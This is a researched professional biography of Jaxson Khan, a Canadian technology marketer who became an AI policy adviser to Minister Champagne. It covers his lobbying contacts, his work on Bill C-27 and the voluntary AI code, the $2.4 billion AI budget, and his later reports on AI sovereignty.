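# Jaxson Khan: a professional biography, from technology companies to AI policy in Ottawa

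## Education and technology jobs, to 2022

Jaxson Khan is a Canadian technology consultant who worked in Ottawa as senior policy adviser to François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry. Artificial intelligence was one of his main files there, and interviewers now seek him out to discuss it. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 258* (Geist, 2026), host Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, presented him as having an insider's view of how Canada makes AI policy. Khan now runs a consultancy, Aperture AI, and is a senior fellow at the University of Toronto's Munk School, which teaches global affairs and public policy. Before government, he hosted a podcast about AI and worked at technology companies, mostly in marketing, judging by the roles on record.

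Ministerial advisers in Canada are political appointees. Ministers choose them outside the merit-based hiring used for the permanent public service, which is why advisers are also called exempt staff. They give policy advice that takes the government's political aims into account, and they relay messages between the minister and the department. Their employment ends soon after the minister leaves the post, whereas public servants stay on and owe non-partisan advice to whichever party governs. Public servants also run the department's programmes, and advisers have no authority to give them orders.

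Khan made much the same distinction in *Jaxson Khan*, a Future in Sound podcast interview from shortly after he left government. He spoke of public servants as people he worked with, some of whom had no technical background. He said part of his work was explaining to them what life in a startup is like and how quickly a new technology can arrive.

Much of the published information about his career is in short biographies on the websites of organisations that have hosted or published him. These are effectively one source, since they share wording. The Munk School's *Jaxson Khan* (2026) and *Jaxson Khan* from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, open with the same sentence, which credits him with more than ten years of "driving innovation" in business, government and charities. Poets & Thinkers' *Jaxson Khan*, a podcast guest page, shares their phrase about his "pivotal role" in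 government. The Munk School and ITIF also make the same mistake, crediting him with an Alumni Award of Distinction from his old college, which actually gave him its award for young alumni.

Khan very probably supplied these biographies, as hosts commonly ask guests to do. They may still be accurate, but five pages that give the same job title are about as good evidence as one. A fact is better supported when an organization with its own records, such as a university, also confirms it.

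### Student years

Khan's first public roles were in school politics. In June 2012, Western News, the news service of Western University in London, Ontario, profiled him a few months before he started there. He had already represented pupils as a student trustee on the Peel District School Board, which runs public schools in the suburbs west of Toronto, and had been chief executive of the Ontario Student Trustees' Association. Youth in Motion, a national charity, had recently given him one of its Top 20 Under Twenty awards.

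This led him to co-found the Student Voice Initiative. In 2012 he described it as a network in which established student leaders across Canada passed on their skills to the next group, who would then do the same. He argued that governments and schools that hope to produce good citizens should let people take part in decisions while they are still young. He was also drawing attention to mental health, and he told Western News that he could see himself in public service, business, public health or international relations.

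Khan spent his first year at Huron University College, a small college affiliated with Western, studying abroad at the Bader International Study Centre in Herstmonceux Castle, England, where he became president of the student council. He returned to Huron for his second year and became federal affairs commissioner of the University Students' Council, according to a second Western News profile, from April 2014. In that role he represented students from Western and its affiliated colleges on Parliament Hill, years before he took a job in a minister's office.

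The 2014 profile marked Khan's 3M National Student Fellowship. 3M Canada and the Society for Teaching and Learning in Higher Education had created the award two years earlier for undergraduates who show outstanding leadership. Khan was one of that year's ten fellows, who each received $5,000. He was in his third year of Global Development Studies and chaired the board of the Student Voice Initiative, which Western News now described as a movement for student leadership policies across Canada.

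The same profile lists many other activities. Khan had helped start a student advisory council at the *Globe and Mail* newspaper, was a leader of the Young Diplomats of Canada, and co-chaired a youth health programme of the drug company AstraZeneca. He had represented Canada at the G8 Youth Summit and had travelled or done research in 15 countries. Western News presumably got most of this from Khan, and the list shows little about how much work each role involved. The fellowship and the students' council post are easier to assess because another body had to select him for each.

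### Degrees and the alumni award

In 2012 Khan expected to study at Western's Richard Ivey School of Business. He had advance admission to its honours business programme, and Western News reported that he would start in 2013. But in April 2014, when he would have been near the end of his first year there, Western News described him as a third-year Global Development Studies student at Huron and did not mention Ivey. None of his later biographies lists an Ivey degree. He seems to have dropped the plan and has not publicly explained why.

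*Alumni Achievement Awards*, Huron University's list of its prize-winners, gives Khan's degree as "BA '15". That fits his 2014 plan to work for eight months and return in the winter to complete his studies. A July 2019 biography in Metacast's *Artificial Intelligence For Progress And Economic Growth, With Jaxson Khan* instead credits him with an honours BA in global development from the University of Western Ontario, the older name of Western University. This is almost certainly the same degree, because Huron is affiliated with Western.

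His second degree is an Executive MBA from Quantic School of Business and Technology. The only sources for it are his own biographies, and none gives a year. The 2019 biography lists only the BA under education, while the Munk School's, from March 2026, lists both degrees, so he probably earned the MBA between those dates.

In 2024, well after these studies, Huron University listed Khan as the winner of its Young Alumni Award of Distinction, which is reserved for people under 35. His biographies omit the word "young", which turns the name into that of a separate prize, the Alumni Award of Distinction, won that year by another graduate, Natalie Biderman. Huron planned to present the 2024 awards at its homecoming weekend in late September.

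### Jobs at technology companies

Five employers appear in accounts of Khan's career before government: Microsoft, Influitive, Nudge AI, Paddle and Fable. Wave's *Jaxson Khan*, an author biography from his time in the minister's office, lists four of them, and the host of Future in Sound named all five. Neither source gives dates. Other records show a rough order for only some of the jobs.

Khan's first employer in this period was Microsoft Canada. In April 2014, Western News reported that he was about to spend eight months there in a project management role before returning to Huron to graduate. Nothing indicates that he worked at the company again, so "Microsoft" in later lists of his employers most likely refers to this undergraduate job.

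Influitive sold software for what it called advocate marketing. According to HWVP's *Influitive*, an investor's page about the company, a business invited its most satisfied customers into an online community and set them "challenges", such as writing a product review or referring a possible buyer. Customers earned points and badges for each challenge and could exchange them for perks. Demand Gen Report's *Exclusive Q&A* (2017) put attendance at the company's annual conference at about 1,000. Khan's job at Influitive and the years he held it are not on record.

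Khan was head of marketing at Nudge AI, a startup that made software to help salespeople keep up their business relationships. Episode descriptions for his podcast put the company's name after his in September and December 2018. By July 2019 Metacast described the job in the past tense, so he left between December and July. An author page at Springboard calls Nudge "Canada's AI Company of the Year in 2018" but doesn't name the awarding body. According to Future in Sound, Affinity later bought Nudge.

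After Nudge, he worked for himself for a while. Metacast and Springboard both describe him as chief executive of Khan & Associates, a firm that advised on strategy, communications and growth. The number of associates and clients it had is unknown, and the firm no longer appears in his recent biographies. He was also mentoring startups through Techstars and teaching at Product Faculty in 2019.

The Future in Sound host said that LinkedIn had acquired Khan's Paddle. This matches Paddle HR, a firm of 11 to 50 people that joined LinkedIn in March 2022, according to Wellfound's *Paddle HR careers*. She can't have meant the London company called Paddle, which handles payments and billing for software firms. That company was still independent in May 2022, when it bought ProfitWell, as Perez (2022) reported in *Post Series D Raise, Paddle Acquires ProfitWell for $200M*.

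Paddle HR's software helped large companies keep their staff by showing them other careers within the company. It trained a machine learning model on the career histories of some 475 million people and the client's personnel data to predict an employee's next move. Khan also has a circumstantial personal link to the company. The Org's *Patrick Whelan* shows that its co-founder and chief executive had earlier been president of the University Students' Council at Western, for which Khan was federal affairs commissioner. No account links Khan to "Paddle HR" by its full name, but the LinkedIn sale leaves little doubt that this is the right company. Again, no account gives his role or dates there.

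Fable is the last of the five that can be dated, even loosely. The company tests the accessibility of websites and other digital products by having people with disabilities use them, rather than relying only on automated checks. Khan was "Senior Growth Manager" when he discussed web accessibility on the podcast Marketing Talks, and is listed as "Director of Growth" in the Munk School and ITIF biographies. The episode is undated, but its notes link to an article of 7 December 2020, so it came out on or after that day. A promotion is the most likely explanation for the two titles, though no record of one has turned up.

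Fable influenced how Khan talks about AI. On Future in Sound, he argued that AI helps people with disabilities in some settings and hurts them in others, and that nobody has fully tested which. He said companies should therefore test their products with a varied group of users, including disabled people, which is roughly what Fable pitches to its customers.

Khan told Future in Sound that he had worked in "early AI startups", which describes both Nudge AI and Paddle HR. His host went further and said that he had built businesses that use AI, but the record doesn't support that. All his recorded startup titles are in marketing or growth, which means finding customers and explaining the product to them, and there is no sign that he designed or trained the systems. He would have learned how a young AI company sells and what worries the people running it, which is useful in a ministry that deals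 with such companies.

### The Ask AI podcast

Khan's best-documented involvement with AI before government is Ask AI, a volunteer-produced podcast on Canada's AI sector. The wider Ask AI project began in 2017 and also ran a newsletter, a chatbot and live events. Khan's biographies call him its co-creator and host. In a 2022 farewell note, the people who ran the show thanked him for "inspiring this podcast" and for his generosity as a volunteer, which at least partly supports that description.

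The podcast *Ask AI* had several hosts, including Melissa Kargiannakis and Carolyne Pelletier, so Khan did not interview every guest. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Ask AI*, which gives episode dates and the show's own descriptions, lists him as host of seven episodes.

| Date | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2018 | Ben Alarie, Blue J Legal | AI and the legal profession (co-host Heather Evans) |
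| 26 September 2018 | Wendy Cukier, Diversity Institute, and Mark Patterson, Magnet | Diversity, automation and the future of work |
| 1 December 2018 | Ozge Yeloglu, Microsoft Canada | Her route into data science |
| 30 September 2021 | Anna Kazantseva, National Research Council | Preserving Indigenous languages |
| 18 November 2021 | Lawrence Richer, University of Alberta | How clinical researchers approach AI |
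| 7 December 2021 | Mark Speaker, specialist in industrial technology | AI in carbon-intensive industries |
| 4 March 2022 | Samuel Aparicio, University of British Columbia | Predicting breast cancer |

Ask AI's hosting page for the show gives the same host credits as the catalogue for the four episodes from 2021 and 2022. The credits for the three 2018 episodes come only from the catalogue. Seven is a minimum for the episodes Khan hosted, because many descriptions from the years in between use "we" without naming the host, and Metacast still listed him as a host in July 2019.

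It is unclear whether Khan interviewed some of the show's most prominent guests, because the episode descriptions don't name the interviewer. Jean-François Gagné, chief executive of the Montreal startup Element AI, appeared in November 2020 and discussed the role of government in AI, among other topics. Carolyn Watters, chief digital research officer of the National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, appeared in January 2021, and Stéphane Létourneau of Mila, the Montreal AI research institute, in February. In 2018 and 2019 the show also interviewed Canada's chief information officer, an official who had opened up the drafting of federal AI policy through a shared online document, and the person in charge of a $125 million national AI research programme. Any of these interviews would have been a good introduction to the people Khan later dealt with in Ottawa.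 Kazantseva is the only federal guest he certainly interviewed, and they discussed language technology.

Microsoft's sponsorship of the podcast is harder to confirm. The Munk School's biography credits Khan with securing it, but ITIF's otherwise nearly identical text omits it. The only sponsor listed on Ask AI's hosting page is Cinchy, a Toronto data company. That page goes back only to late 2020, so Microsoft may well have sponsored an earlier series. Two of its Canadian employees were guests in the second half of 2018. The claim rests on Khan's word, and no evidence found so far contradicts it.

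The breast cancer episode of 4 March 2022 was his last. In the episode description, Ask AI said goodbye to him, praised his support for Canada's AI sector and wished him luck, but did not name the job he was leaving for. Ask AI continued the show with other hosts and was still releasing episodes in December 2025.

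## The post in Champagne's office

Khan got the job through an "old friend", he said in *AI Sovereignty & the Literacy Gap*, a Poets & Thinkers podcast interview. The friend told him that a federal minister wanted "basically a tech person that could own a few policy files". Khan accepted and "got thrown into" AI policy, quantum computing, semiconductors and innovation in general, an experience he called a crash course in public policy.

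Nobody else has described the hiring, but the story is plausible, since ministers pick their own advisers and personal contacts matter a lot. An adviser who "owns" a file in a minister's office usually follows one subject closely, reads the department's advice on it, meets the people a policy would affect and warns the minister of trouble.

The office already had a policy director, Boyan Gerasimov. Ryckewaert (2022) reported his appointment that February in *New hires abound in Innovation Minister Champagne's team*, published in the Ottawa newspaper The Hill Times. Gerasimov later joined six of Khan's meetings on Bill C-27, the government's privacy and AI bill. He was probably Khan's boss, since policy directors normally supervise the policy advisers.

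### Dates and title

No source gives the month in which Khan started or left, but other records narrow down both.

Khan probably started between March and June 2022. Ask AI said goodbye to him on 4 March. The earliest dated record of him in the minister's office is of a 30 June meeting with the Alliance for Privacy and Innovation in Canada, included in a list of meetings that Champagne (2023) sent to the House of Commons industry committee.

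He left between 16 May and 8 October 2024. The latest lobbying report that names him is dated 16 May, according to Lobbied Canada, which republishes data from the federal lobbying registry. Lobbyists reported contacts with him on five days between 9 and 16 May, so he was evidently still busy in the job. In an interview on *Future in Sound*, released on 8 October according to Re:Co's episode list, he said he had "recently left" the government and that a Commons committee was still studying the AI bill. He therefore spent at least 22 months in the post, and probably no more than 31.

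Lobbying records name ministers' staff because they can influence a minister's decisions. Canadian law treats them as "designated public office holders", along with ministers and senior public servants. According to the Registry of Lobbyists' *Recent Monthly Communication Reports*, lobbyists must report every oral communication arranged in advance with these office holders by the 15th of the following month. They don't have to report emails or chance conversations, so the reports give only a minimum count of contacts.

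When an organisation's own employees do the lobbying, the registry names its most senior paid officer on every report, whether or not that person took part. Lobbied Canada's entries for 9 and 16 May 2024 list Aidan Gomez as contacting Khan on behalf of Cohere, the Toronto AI company that Gomez co-founded and runs, but someone else at Cohere may have made the contact.

The table compares the number of contacts in the registry data with the number of meetings with Khan on Champagne's list, which covers only Bill C-27 and related privacy and AI issues.

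| Organisation | Reported contacts with Khan, whole period | Meetings with Khan in Champagne's list, June 2022 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Canadian Innovators | 11 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 11 | 8 |
| BlackBerry | 9 | 0 |
| Google | 9 | 3 |
| Amazon Web Services | 8 | 3 (including Amazon) |
| Canadian Chamber of Commerce | 8 | 2 |
| Canadian Marketing Association | 7 | 5 |
| Shopify | 6 | 5 |
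| Workday | 5 | 2 |
| ACTRA, the performers' union | 4 | 0 |

BlackBerry stands out because it had nine contacts with Khan but no meeting on the bill. It had registered to lobby on subjects including cybersecurity, intellectual property and research funding, some of which are close to the other files listed in Khan's biographies. We don't know what BlackBerry raised with him. Lobbied Canada shows everything an organisation has registered to discuss with anyone in government, including matters that arose after he left. Google's entry, for example, includes an anti-fraud strategy announced in November 2025.

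Khan appears in the registry data as "Policy Advisor" and in his biographies as "Senior Policy Advisor". The short biography that Wave published while he was still in the post already included "Senior". He may have been promoted, but the difference probably means little, because the lobbyists who file these reports are not careful about titles. In March 2025, for example, the registry listed Anita Anand, a later innovation minister, under two titles for the same job.

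### Bill C-27 and the AI law

The government tabled Bill C-27, which contained three proposed laws, on 16 June 2022. One would have replaced the privacy rules for businesses, and another would have created a tribunal to hear privacy appeals and impose penalties. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have been Canada's first general law on AI.

AIDA put most of its duties on the companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. They would have had to assess the risk of a system harming people or treating them unfairly, take steps to reduce that risk, and check that those steps worked. But the bill as tabled left the definition of "high-impact" and most other details to later government regulations.

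Khan described the design similarly on Future in Sound, saying the law would set broad categories of risk and leave "a lot of flexibility" to regulations. A government can change regulations much faster than an act of Parliament, which helps when the technology is moving quickly. But MPs had to judge the law without knowing whom it would cover. In autumn 2023 Champagne proposed amendments to name classes of high-impact systems in the act itself, including some used in hiring, health care and policing.

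Khan probably had little to do with the bill's original design. It came out two weeks before his first recorded meeting. If he started after leaving Ask AI, he had been in the office for about three months at most by then, and bills of this size take longer to prepare. His part came afterwards, when the government had to hear from the people the bill would affect and decide what to change.

In September 2023, Champagne told members of the industry committee that his office and department had held more than 300 meetings on the bill. In November they asked for details, and he sent them a list of 314 meetings, with dates and the names of those who attended from the government side. An asterisk marks the minister's political staff.

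Khan appears in 70 of the 314 entries. In 58 of these he is the only person named from the government, though other political staff came with him to one of those meetings. The minister's other political staff held just ten meetings without him. This is strong evidence that he handled the bill for Champagne's office from day to day. It is better evidence than any biography because the minister's office compiled the entries for a different purpose.

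Most of the 70 meetings were with companies or business associations. Microsoft had eight, and Shopify and the Canadian Marketing Association had five each. Khan also met insurers, payment companies, a bank and the online furniture retailer Wayfair, which would all have had to follow the new privacy rules. The list doesn't separate meetings about the bill's privacy half from those about its AI half, so much of this work may have had little to do with AI.

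On Future in Sound, Khan said he had tried to meet the people who were most critical, sometimes more often than supporters. The list gives this some support. Of the 70 meetings, five were with Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, three were with the Public Interest Advocacy Centre and one was with the Canadian Civil Liberties Association. Business groups can also be critics, and some of them must have come to complain.

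Public servants at the innovation department, ISED, met many more of the researchers and rights groups. One official, Surdas Mohit, met the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the Citizen Lab and the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group in the bill's first summer. On 28 July 2022 the Canadian Marketing Association met Khan and a colleague from the minister's office and, separately, three of the department's officials. It met two of those officials again the next day.

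Bill C-27 passed second reading, the vote on its general principle, on 24 April 2023, according to a photo caption in The Hill Times' *Isaac Gazendam*, and then went to the industry committee for detailed study. It was still there when Khan left. He told Future in Sound that it might not pass, because the government held a minority of seats. Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended the session and killed all unpassed government bills, including C-27.

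### The voluntary code

In September 2023, while the AI bill was still months or years from taking effect, Champagne launched a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content. Companies that sign it promise, among other things, to assess the risks of their systems, test them and have people monitor them, but there is no penalty for breaking the code. Companies take on more commitments if the public can use their systems directly.

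Khan told Future in Sound that the government meant the code as an interim measure. He said it borrowed from the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from leading AI companies. He also said it was meant to treat tools sold to businesses differently from those aimed at consumers, because they carry different risks.

Khan's own part in writing the code is unclear. Champagne's list includes six round tables on the code between 10 August and 13 September 2023. The last was with Microsoft, Google, IBM, Amazon Web Services, BlackBerry and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Public servants attended all six, but Khan is not listed at any. He met Google and Microsoft on 22 September, a few days before the launch, and they probably discussed the code. When he says "we" created it, he may mean the government.

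He made a bigger claim about the code's success, saying that all the top AI companies in Canada "and the top technology companies" had signed up. This was an overstatement, because Shopify is one of Canada's largest technology companies and its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, publicly refused to support the code when it came out, saying that the country needed more builders and fewer referees. Khan would have known Shopify's views well, because on 11 September he had joined Champagne and Mark Schaan, a senior ISED official, in a meeting with the company. It is the only meeting in the list that names both Khan and the minister.

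The claim may be more accurate for companies whose main business is AI. Cohere, the best known of these in Canada, signed. Whether all the others did depends on which companies count as "top", and the official list of signatories is a more reliable source on who signed than Khan's recollection.

### The Competition Act

The biographies from the Munk School and ITIF credit Khan with a "pivotal role" in passing major reforms to the Competition Act, Canada's main law against monopolies, harmful mergers and misleading advertising. The Poets & Thinkers guest page only lists competition among his files.

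An act of December 2023 abolished the "efficiencies defence", which had let companies go ahead with a merger that reduced competition if the savings were large enough. It also gave the Competition Bureau, the enforcement agency, stronger powers to investigate whole markets. A second act, in June 2024, made it easier to block mergers that create very large market shares and let more private parties bring cases.

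Khan was certainly in the office for the first of these and may have left before the second became law. The innovation minister is responsible for the Competition Act, so an adviser there could well have worked on both. But only his biographies connect him to either, and Champagne's list covers a different bill. He may have done a great deal on competition, but the evidence is much weaker than for C-27.

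Quantum computing, semiconductors and intellectual property also appear in his biographies, and he mentioned the first two on Poets & Thinkers, but no official record shows what he did on any of the three.

### The $2.4 billion for AI

The largest claim in Khan's biographies is that he helped shape $2.4 billion in AI spending. The Munk School and ITIF also credit him with a "pivotal role" in designing what they call a "$2.4 billion AI Sovereign Compute Strategy", where compute means the processors and data centres that AI models need. According to the Poets & Thinkers guest page, he helped develop a $2.4 billion investment in AI "compute, adoption, and safety".

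The second version is accurate. The $2.4 billion was the whole AI package in the federal budget of April 2024, and $2 billion of it was for compute. Another $200 million was to help AI startups bring products to market, and $100 million was to help smaller companies adopt AI. The budget also set aside $50 million for workers whose jobs AI might disrupt, $50 million for a new AI safety institute and $5.1 million for the office that would have enforced AIDA.

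The Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, launched in December 2024, accounts for $2 billion of the package. It provides up to $1 billion for public supercomputers, up to $700 million to encourage companies to build data centres in Canada, and up to $300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing time. The Munk School and ITIF biographies give the total for the whole package as the amount for the strategy, its largest part, and so overstate the strategy by about $400 million. This looks like a mistake made in shortening the description, since "Sovereign Compute Strategy" is the part people have heard of.

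Khan was in the minister's office when the budget came out, a month before the last lobbying report that names him. He could have helped to develop the proposal and get it into the budget, and perhaps worked on the details that summer. But he had left by the time the government settled the final version, and at least two months before it launched the strategy.

His own account fits this timing. He told Poets & Thinkers that startups, and especially larger young companies, kept telling the government that computing was too expensive. The answer he described was to build infrastructure in Canada that firms could rely on in the longer term, and to subsidise their access to computing in the meantime. "When we were in the government we looked at this", he said, and it seemed "potentially a home run". The strategy includes both measures, but this supports his account only a little, because he gave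 the interview after the strategy was public.

It is unclear how "pivotal" Khan was. A package this size needs the approval of the prime minister and the finance minister, then Chrystia Freeland. Public servants work out the costs and write much of the detail. An adviser to Champagne could still have mattered a lot, by persuading him to ask for the money or by telling officials what companies needed. No minister or official has publicly said how much of this Khan did.

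Cohere was one of the first companies to benefit. iPhone in Canada's *Feds Sign AI Agreement with Cohere to Modernize Public Services* (2025) reports that Freeland announced up to $240 million for the company in December 2024. The Investigative Journalism Foundation (IJF) dates the funding to March 2025, which is probably when the agreement was finalized, and says it went towards a $725 million project to provide computing capacity in Canada.

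Cohere's two contacts with Khan in May 2024 came within about a month of the budget, so they may well have concerned compute. The available data don't give the subject. The announcement and the funding both came after he left.

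## Positions and publications since leaving government

Khan told Poets & Thinkers that the year or so after he left Ottawa had been "a mix of traveling and consulting". By the time of the interview he had moved back to Toronto and was working mostly on AI adoption, helping organisations put AI tools to use. He mentioned that a report he had worked on had come out the week before. This was probably a Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) paper of 24 June 2025, which would date the interview to around the start of July. The interview is the earliest evidence for three of the six posts he has held since leaving government.

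| Organisation | Khan's position | Earliest evidence that can be dated |
|---|---|---|
| LawAI | Chief of staff | March 2026, as a past job |
| Aperture AI | Chief executive | About July 2025 |
| Munk School | Senior fellow | About July 2025 |
| Human Feedback Foundation | Board director | About July 2025 |
| AI Competitiveness Project, Munk School | Co-director | About June 2026 |
| Venture for Canada | Member of the AI Advisory Council | About June 2026 |

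Khan was chief of staff at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank. One of its researchers works on AI safety, biosecurity and free speech questions in American AI regulation, according to Lawfare's *Bahrad A. Sokhansanj*. A chief of staff usually helps the head of an organisation run it and does little of the research. Khan's own biographies are the only sources for the job, and none gives dates. The Poets & Thinkers guest page already describes it in the past tense, so he probably held it for some months between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

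The Munk School describes Aperture AI's clients as "major corporations and governments", and Khan said in 2025 that he was working with some of Canada's largest companies. None of his biographies names a client or gives the firm's size.

Venture for Canada is a charity that prepares young people for work in startups. Only ITIF mentions Khan's seat on its AI Advisory Council. ITIF's page is undated, but it lists a panel on cloud sovereignty from 9 June 2026.

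### Work with nonprofits

The Human Feedback Foundation is a Toronto organisation that wants to fund charities and help them become leaders in AI, according to Future of Good's *How a new foundation wants to help non-profits lead the conversation*. Elena Yunusov founded and runs it. In *Meeting the Moment*, she links it to the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

The foundation leads a national programme, Responsible AI Adoption for Social Impact (RAISE). According to Digital Supercluster's *Responsible AI Adoption for Social Impact (RAISE)* (2025), only 4.8% of Canadian nonprofits reported using AI, about half the rate in the private sector. The Dais, a policy institute, is training 500 nonprofit workers under the programme. Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto startup accelerator, spends a year helping five organisations adopt AI. BetaKit's *Government-backed program aims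 to help Canadian non-profits adopt responsible AI* lists them as the CAMH Foundation, the Canadian Cancer Society, CanadaHelps, Achēv and Furniture Bank. OpenAI engineers help the five organisations build tools, according to The Logic's *OpenAI and Creative Destruction Lab team to help charities adopt AI*.

Khan told Poets & Thinkers that he was helping to run an accelerator for "the five largest nonprofits in Canada". He almost certainly meant this accelerator, though his exact role is not on record. The five are large but not the country's largest; Furniture Bank, which passes on donated furniture, is far smaller than the Canadian Cancer Society. Khan also said he was helping a group write a playbook on responsible AI for nonprofits. This may be part of RAISE, which was due to produce a framework for governing AI.

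### The Munk School and the RBC paper

Khan teaches a master's course on digital transformation and AI policy at the Munk School. He had already mentioned "the students that I teach" in the 2025 interview. The course's detailed content and the start date of his fellowship are not on record.

His earliest datable publication from this period is a paper about why so few Canadian companies use AI. RBC's research group produced it with the Munk School. Khan called it "our research", but it is unclear how much of it he wrote.

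RBC's *Bridging the Imagination Gap* (2025) reported that 12% of Canadian firms had built AI into their products or services, one of the lowest shares in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The title refers to the failure of many businesses, especially small ones, to see how AI could be useful to them. RBC also cited a survey in which 97% of the small and medium-sized firms using AI said it had brought tangible benefits. This is weak evidence that other firms would benefit, because those with the most to gain probably adopted AI first.

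Khan explained some of the paper's advice to Poets & Thinkers. Managers can face so many possible uses of AI that they never choose one, which the paper calls the "paralysis of plenty". He suggested that they estimate the productivity lost with each month of delay and take the figure to their board. He also warned against testing AI only on minor tasks, because a company can run such tests forever without changing its main business. The estimate is only as reliable as the trial it is based on, and it leaves out what a company might save by waiting for cheaper or better tools. Advice to move quickly also suits anyone who sells help with AI adoption, though it may still be right.

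Khan later wrote in Policy Options, a public policy magazine, that 19.2% of businesses were using AI in mid-2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier, according to Statistics Canada.

### *Sovereign by Design*

Khan's most substantial publication is *Sovereign by Design: Strategic Options for Canadian AI Sovereignty*, which the Munk School released on 10 March 2026. His co-author, Sean Mullin, is an economist who once advised a prime minister and founded the Brookfield Institute, a think tank on innovation policy. They wrote it for the school's AI Competitiveness Project, which looks for ways to strengthen Canada's position in AI. The project's page lists its team as Khan, Mullin and Janice Stein, the school's founding director.

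Mullin and Khan define sovereignty as "freedom from coercion". In a later report on sovereign AI, RBC spelled this out as the ability to choose AI models, hardware and the laws that govern data, and to replace a supplier under pressure. By this standard, a country could import most of its AI and still be sovereign, as long as no foreign company or government could do it much harm by cutting off supply. A Canadian-owned data centre might not be enough if all its chips came from one foreign company.

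To find where Canada is most exposed, they divided AI into seven layers. AcademicJobs' *Sovereign AI for Canada* lists these as data and its governance, physical infrastructure and networks, computing hardware, cloud services, foundation models (the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT), the software that manages models, and applications. They then rated the risk in each layer on five dimensions:

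- **Jurisdictional:** whose law applies.
- **Operational:** how well the service would survive a disruption.
- **Technological:** how easily Canada could switch to something else.
- **Societal:** whether the systems are biased.
- **Economic:** what they cost and how much leverage suppliers have.

Computing hardware and cloud services came out worst. Khan explained the hardware problem at a Munk School event, which Lowey (2026) reported on in *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada*. One company in Taiwan makes most AI chips, the Dutch company ASML designs nearly all of the machines that make them, and Nvidia in the United States produces most of the advanced chip designs. Khan thought it would be very hard for Canada to change this significantly in the next five to ten years.

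The cloud problem is mainly legal. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of Canada's advanced data centres, and the US CLOUD Act can compel American companies to hand over data they store in Canada. Keeping data in the country is therefore not enough to keep it under Canadian control. Digital Journal's *Canada helped invent AI, but may end up renting it back* explains that the options for cloud services vary with the sensitivity of the data.

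| Model | Who controls the infrastructure | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted | Canadian institutions, completely | National security and critical government operations |
| Juridical | Domestic cloud companies subject only to Canadian law | Other sensitive data |
| Contractual | Global companies, with legal and contractual safeguards | Less sensitive work |

The contractual model gives the least protection, since a contract can't exempt an American company from American law. At the event, Khan suggested that Canadians could keep the encryption keys, so that the cloud company would have only unreadable data to hand over. This works well for stored files but is harder with AI, because most systems have to decrypt data before they can process it.

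The scheme also depends on officials labelling data correctly. Mullin and Khan think the government often classifies information as more sensitive than it is, which leaves departments paying for unnecessary protection or unable to use the best tools. They propose new classification rules and purchasing rules to match.

They don't expect Canada to make its own advanced chips. They suggest that it instead offer access to its clean electricity and critical minerals in exchange for a guaranteed supply, and buy from more countries. The success of such an exchange would depend on how much suppliers need what Canada has. They also suggest that allied countries pool computing power to build open-source models. Within Ottawa, they want to bring together digital and AI responsibilities now spread across at least six departments and agencies. They also wanted Canada to protect its right to make digital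 policy in the July 2026 review of its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico.

The Munk School summary presents these as options for policymakers, who would choose partly by cost, but it gives no cost for any of them. Khan acknowledged at the event that Canadian-owned infrastructure might cost more, a difference he called a "sovereignty premium". The size of that premium matters, since a plan that makes sense at an extra 10% might not at double the price. Stein also noted that trade rules, including those of the World Trade Organization, limit how far Canada can favour its own companies.

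The report has drawn little direct criticism. GoGeomatics' *The Sovereign Illusion* uses it to argue that Canada's debate has focused on hardware and neglected who governs the data. That criticism seems to fit the federal budget better than it fits Mullin and Khan's report, which made data governance one of its seven layers. RBC reused their risk ratings but was more optimistic about infrastructure, citing projects by Cohere, Bell, TELUS and others. Lowey calls both authors "key architects" of the federal compute strategy, so they were partly writing about gaps in a policy they had helped to shape.

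### The case for public AI

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, joined the authors and Stein at the event on 30 March 2026. He and Sanders had recently made a more radical proposal in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), which argues that Canada should pay for an AI model that universities and public agencies would build and run.

Sanders and Schneier mainly argue that companies design AI to serve their owners. They point to the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence, and some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company did so only after the attack. Sanders and Schneier want public institutions that answer to voters to make such decisions. Buying from a Canadian company wouldn't satisfy them, because such a company would still be run for profit.

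Their example is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025. Anyone can use it or build on it for free. It has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and cost far less to build than the largest commercial models. Sanders and Schneier estimate that it is perhaps a hundredth of the size of those models and that its performance is a year or two behind theirs.

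Mullin and Khan worry about who could cut off Canada's AI or force a company to hand over its data, so they see Cohere as an asset. Sanders and Schneier are concerned with whose interests the AI serves, and there Cohere has the same problem as OpenAI. A public model would help with both concerns, but only at the model layer. It would still need foreign chips, and Schneier accepted at the event that Canada could never build every layer itself.

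Khan told Poets & Thinkers that he was "a big believer" in public AI, and the open-source models that he and Mullin want allies to build would be a version of it. Sanders and Schneier say that a model that is a year or two behind is good enough for most purposes. Schneier added that the gap was shrinking and that a public model could be a "bargaining chip" with companies. Khan's later writing, however, puts much more weight on having the best tools.

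### What to buy and what to build

Khan also wrote a policy brief, *Canadian AI sovereignty*, with Mike Jancik for the consulting firm Deloitte. It is undated but cites work from November 2025, so it came out then or later. The brief proposes three questions for any public spending in the name of sovereignty: whether the spending serves a real public interest in controlling the technology or the data, whether the Canadian product can compete with foreign ones, and whether Canada can afford to build, maintain and update it.

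They think a project that passes only the first test is justified only for a few very sensitive uses. In other cases the government could set conditions for foreign suppliers, or share the cost with allies. They think a plan to replace the big American cloud companies altogether would "decisively" fail the second and third tests. They also warn that some Canadian firms may be calling for sovereignty to protect themselves from competitors.

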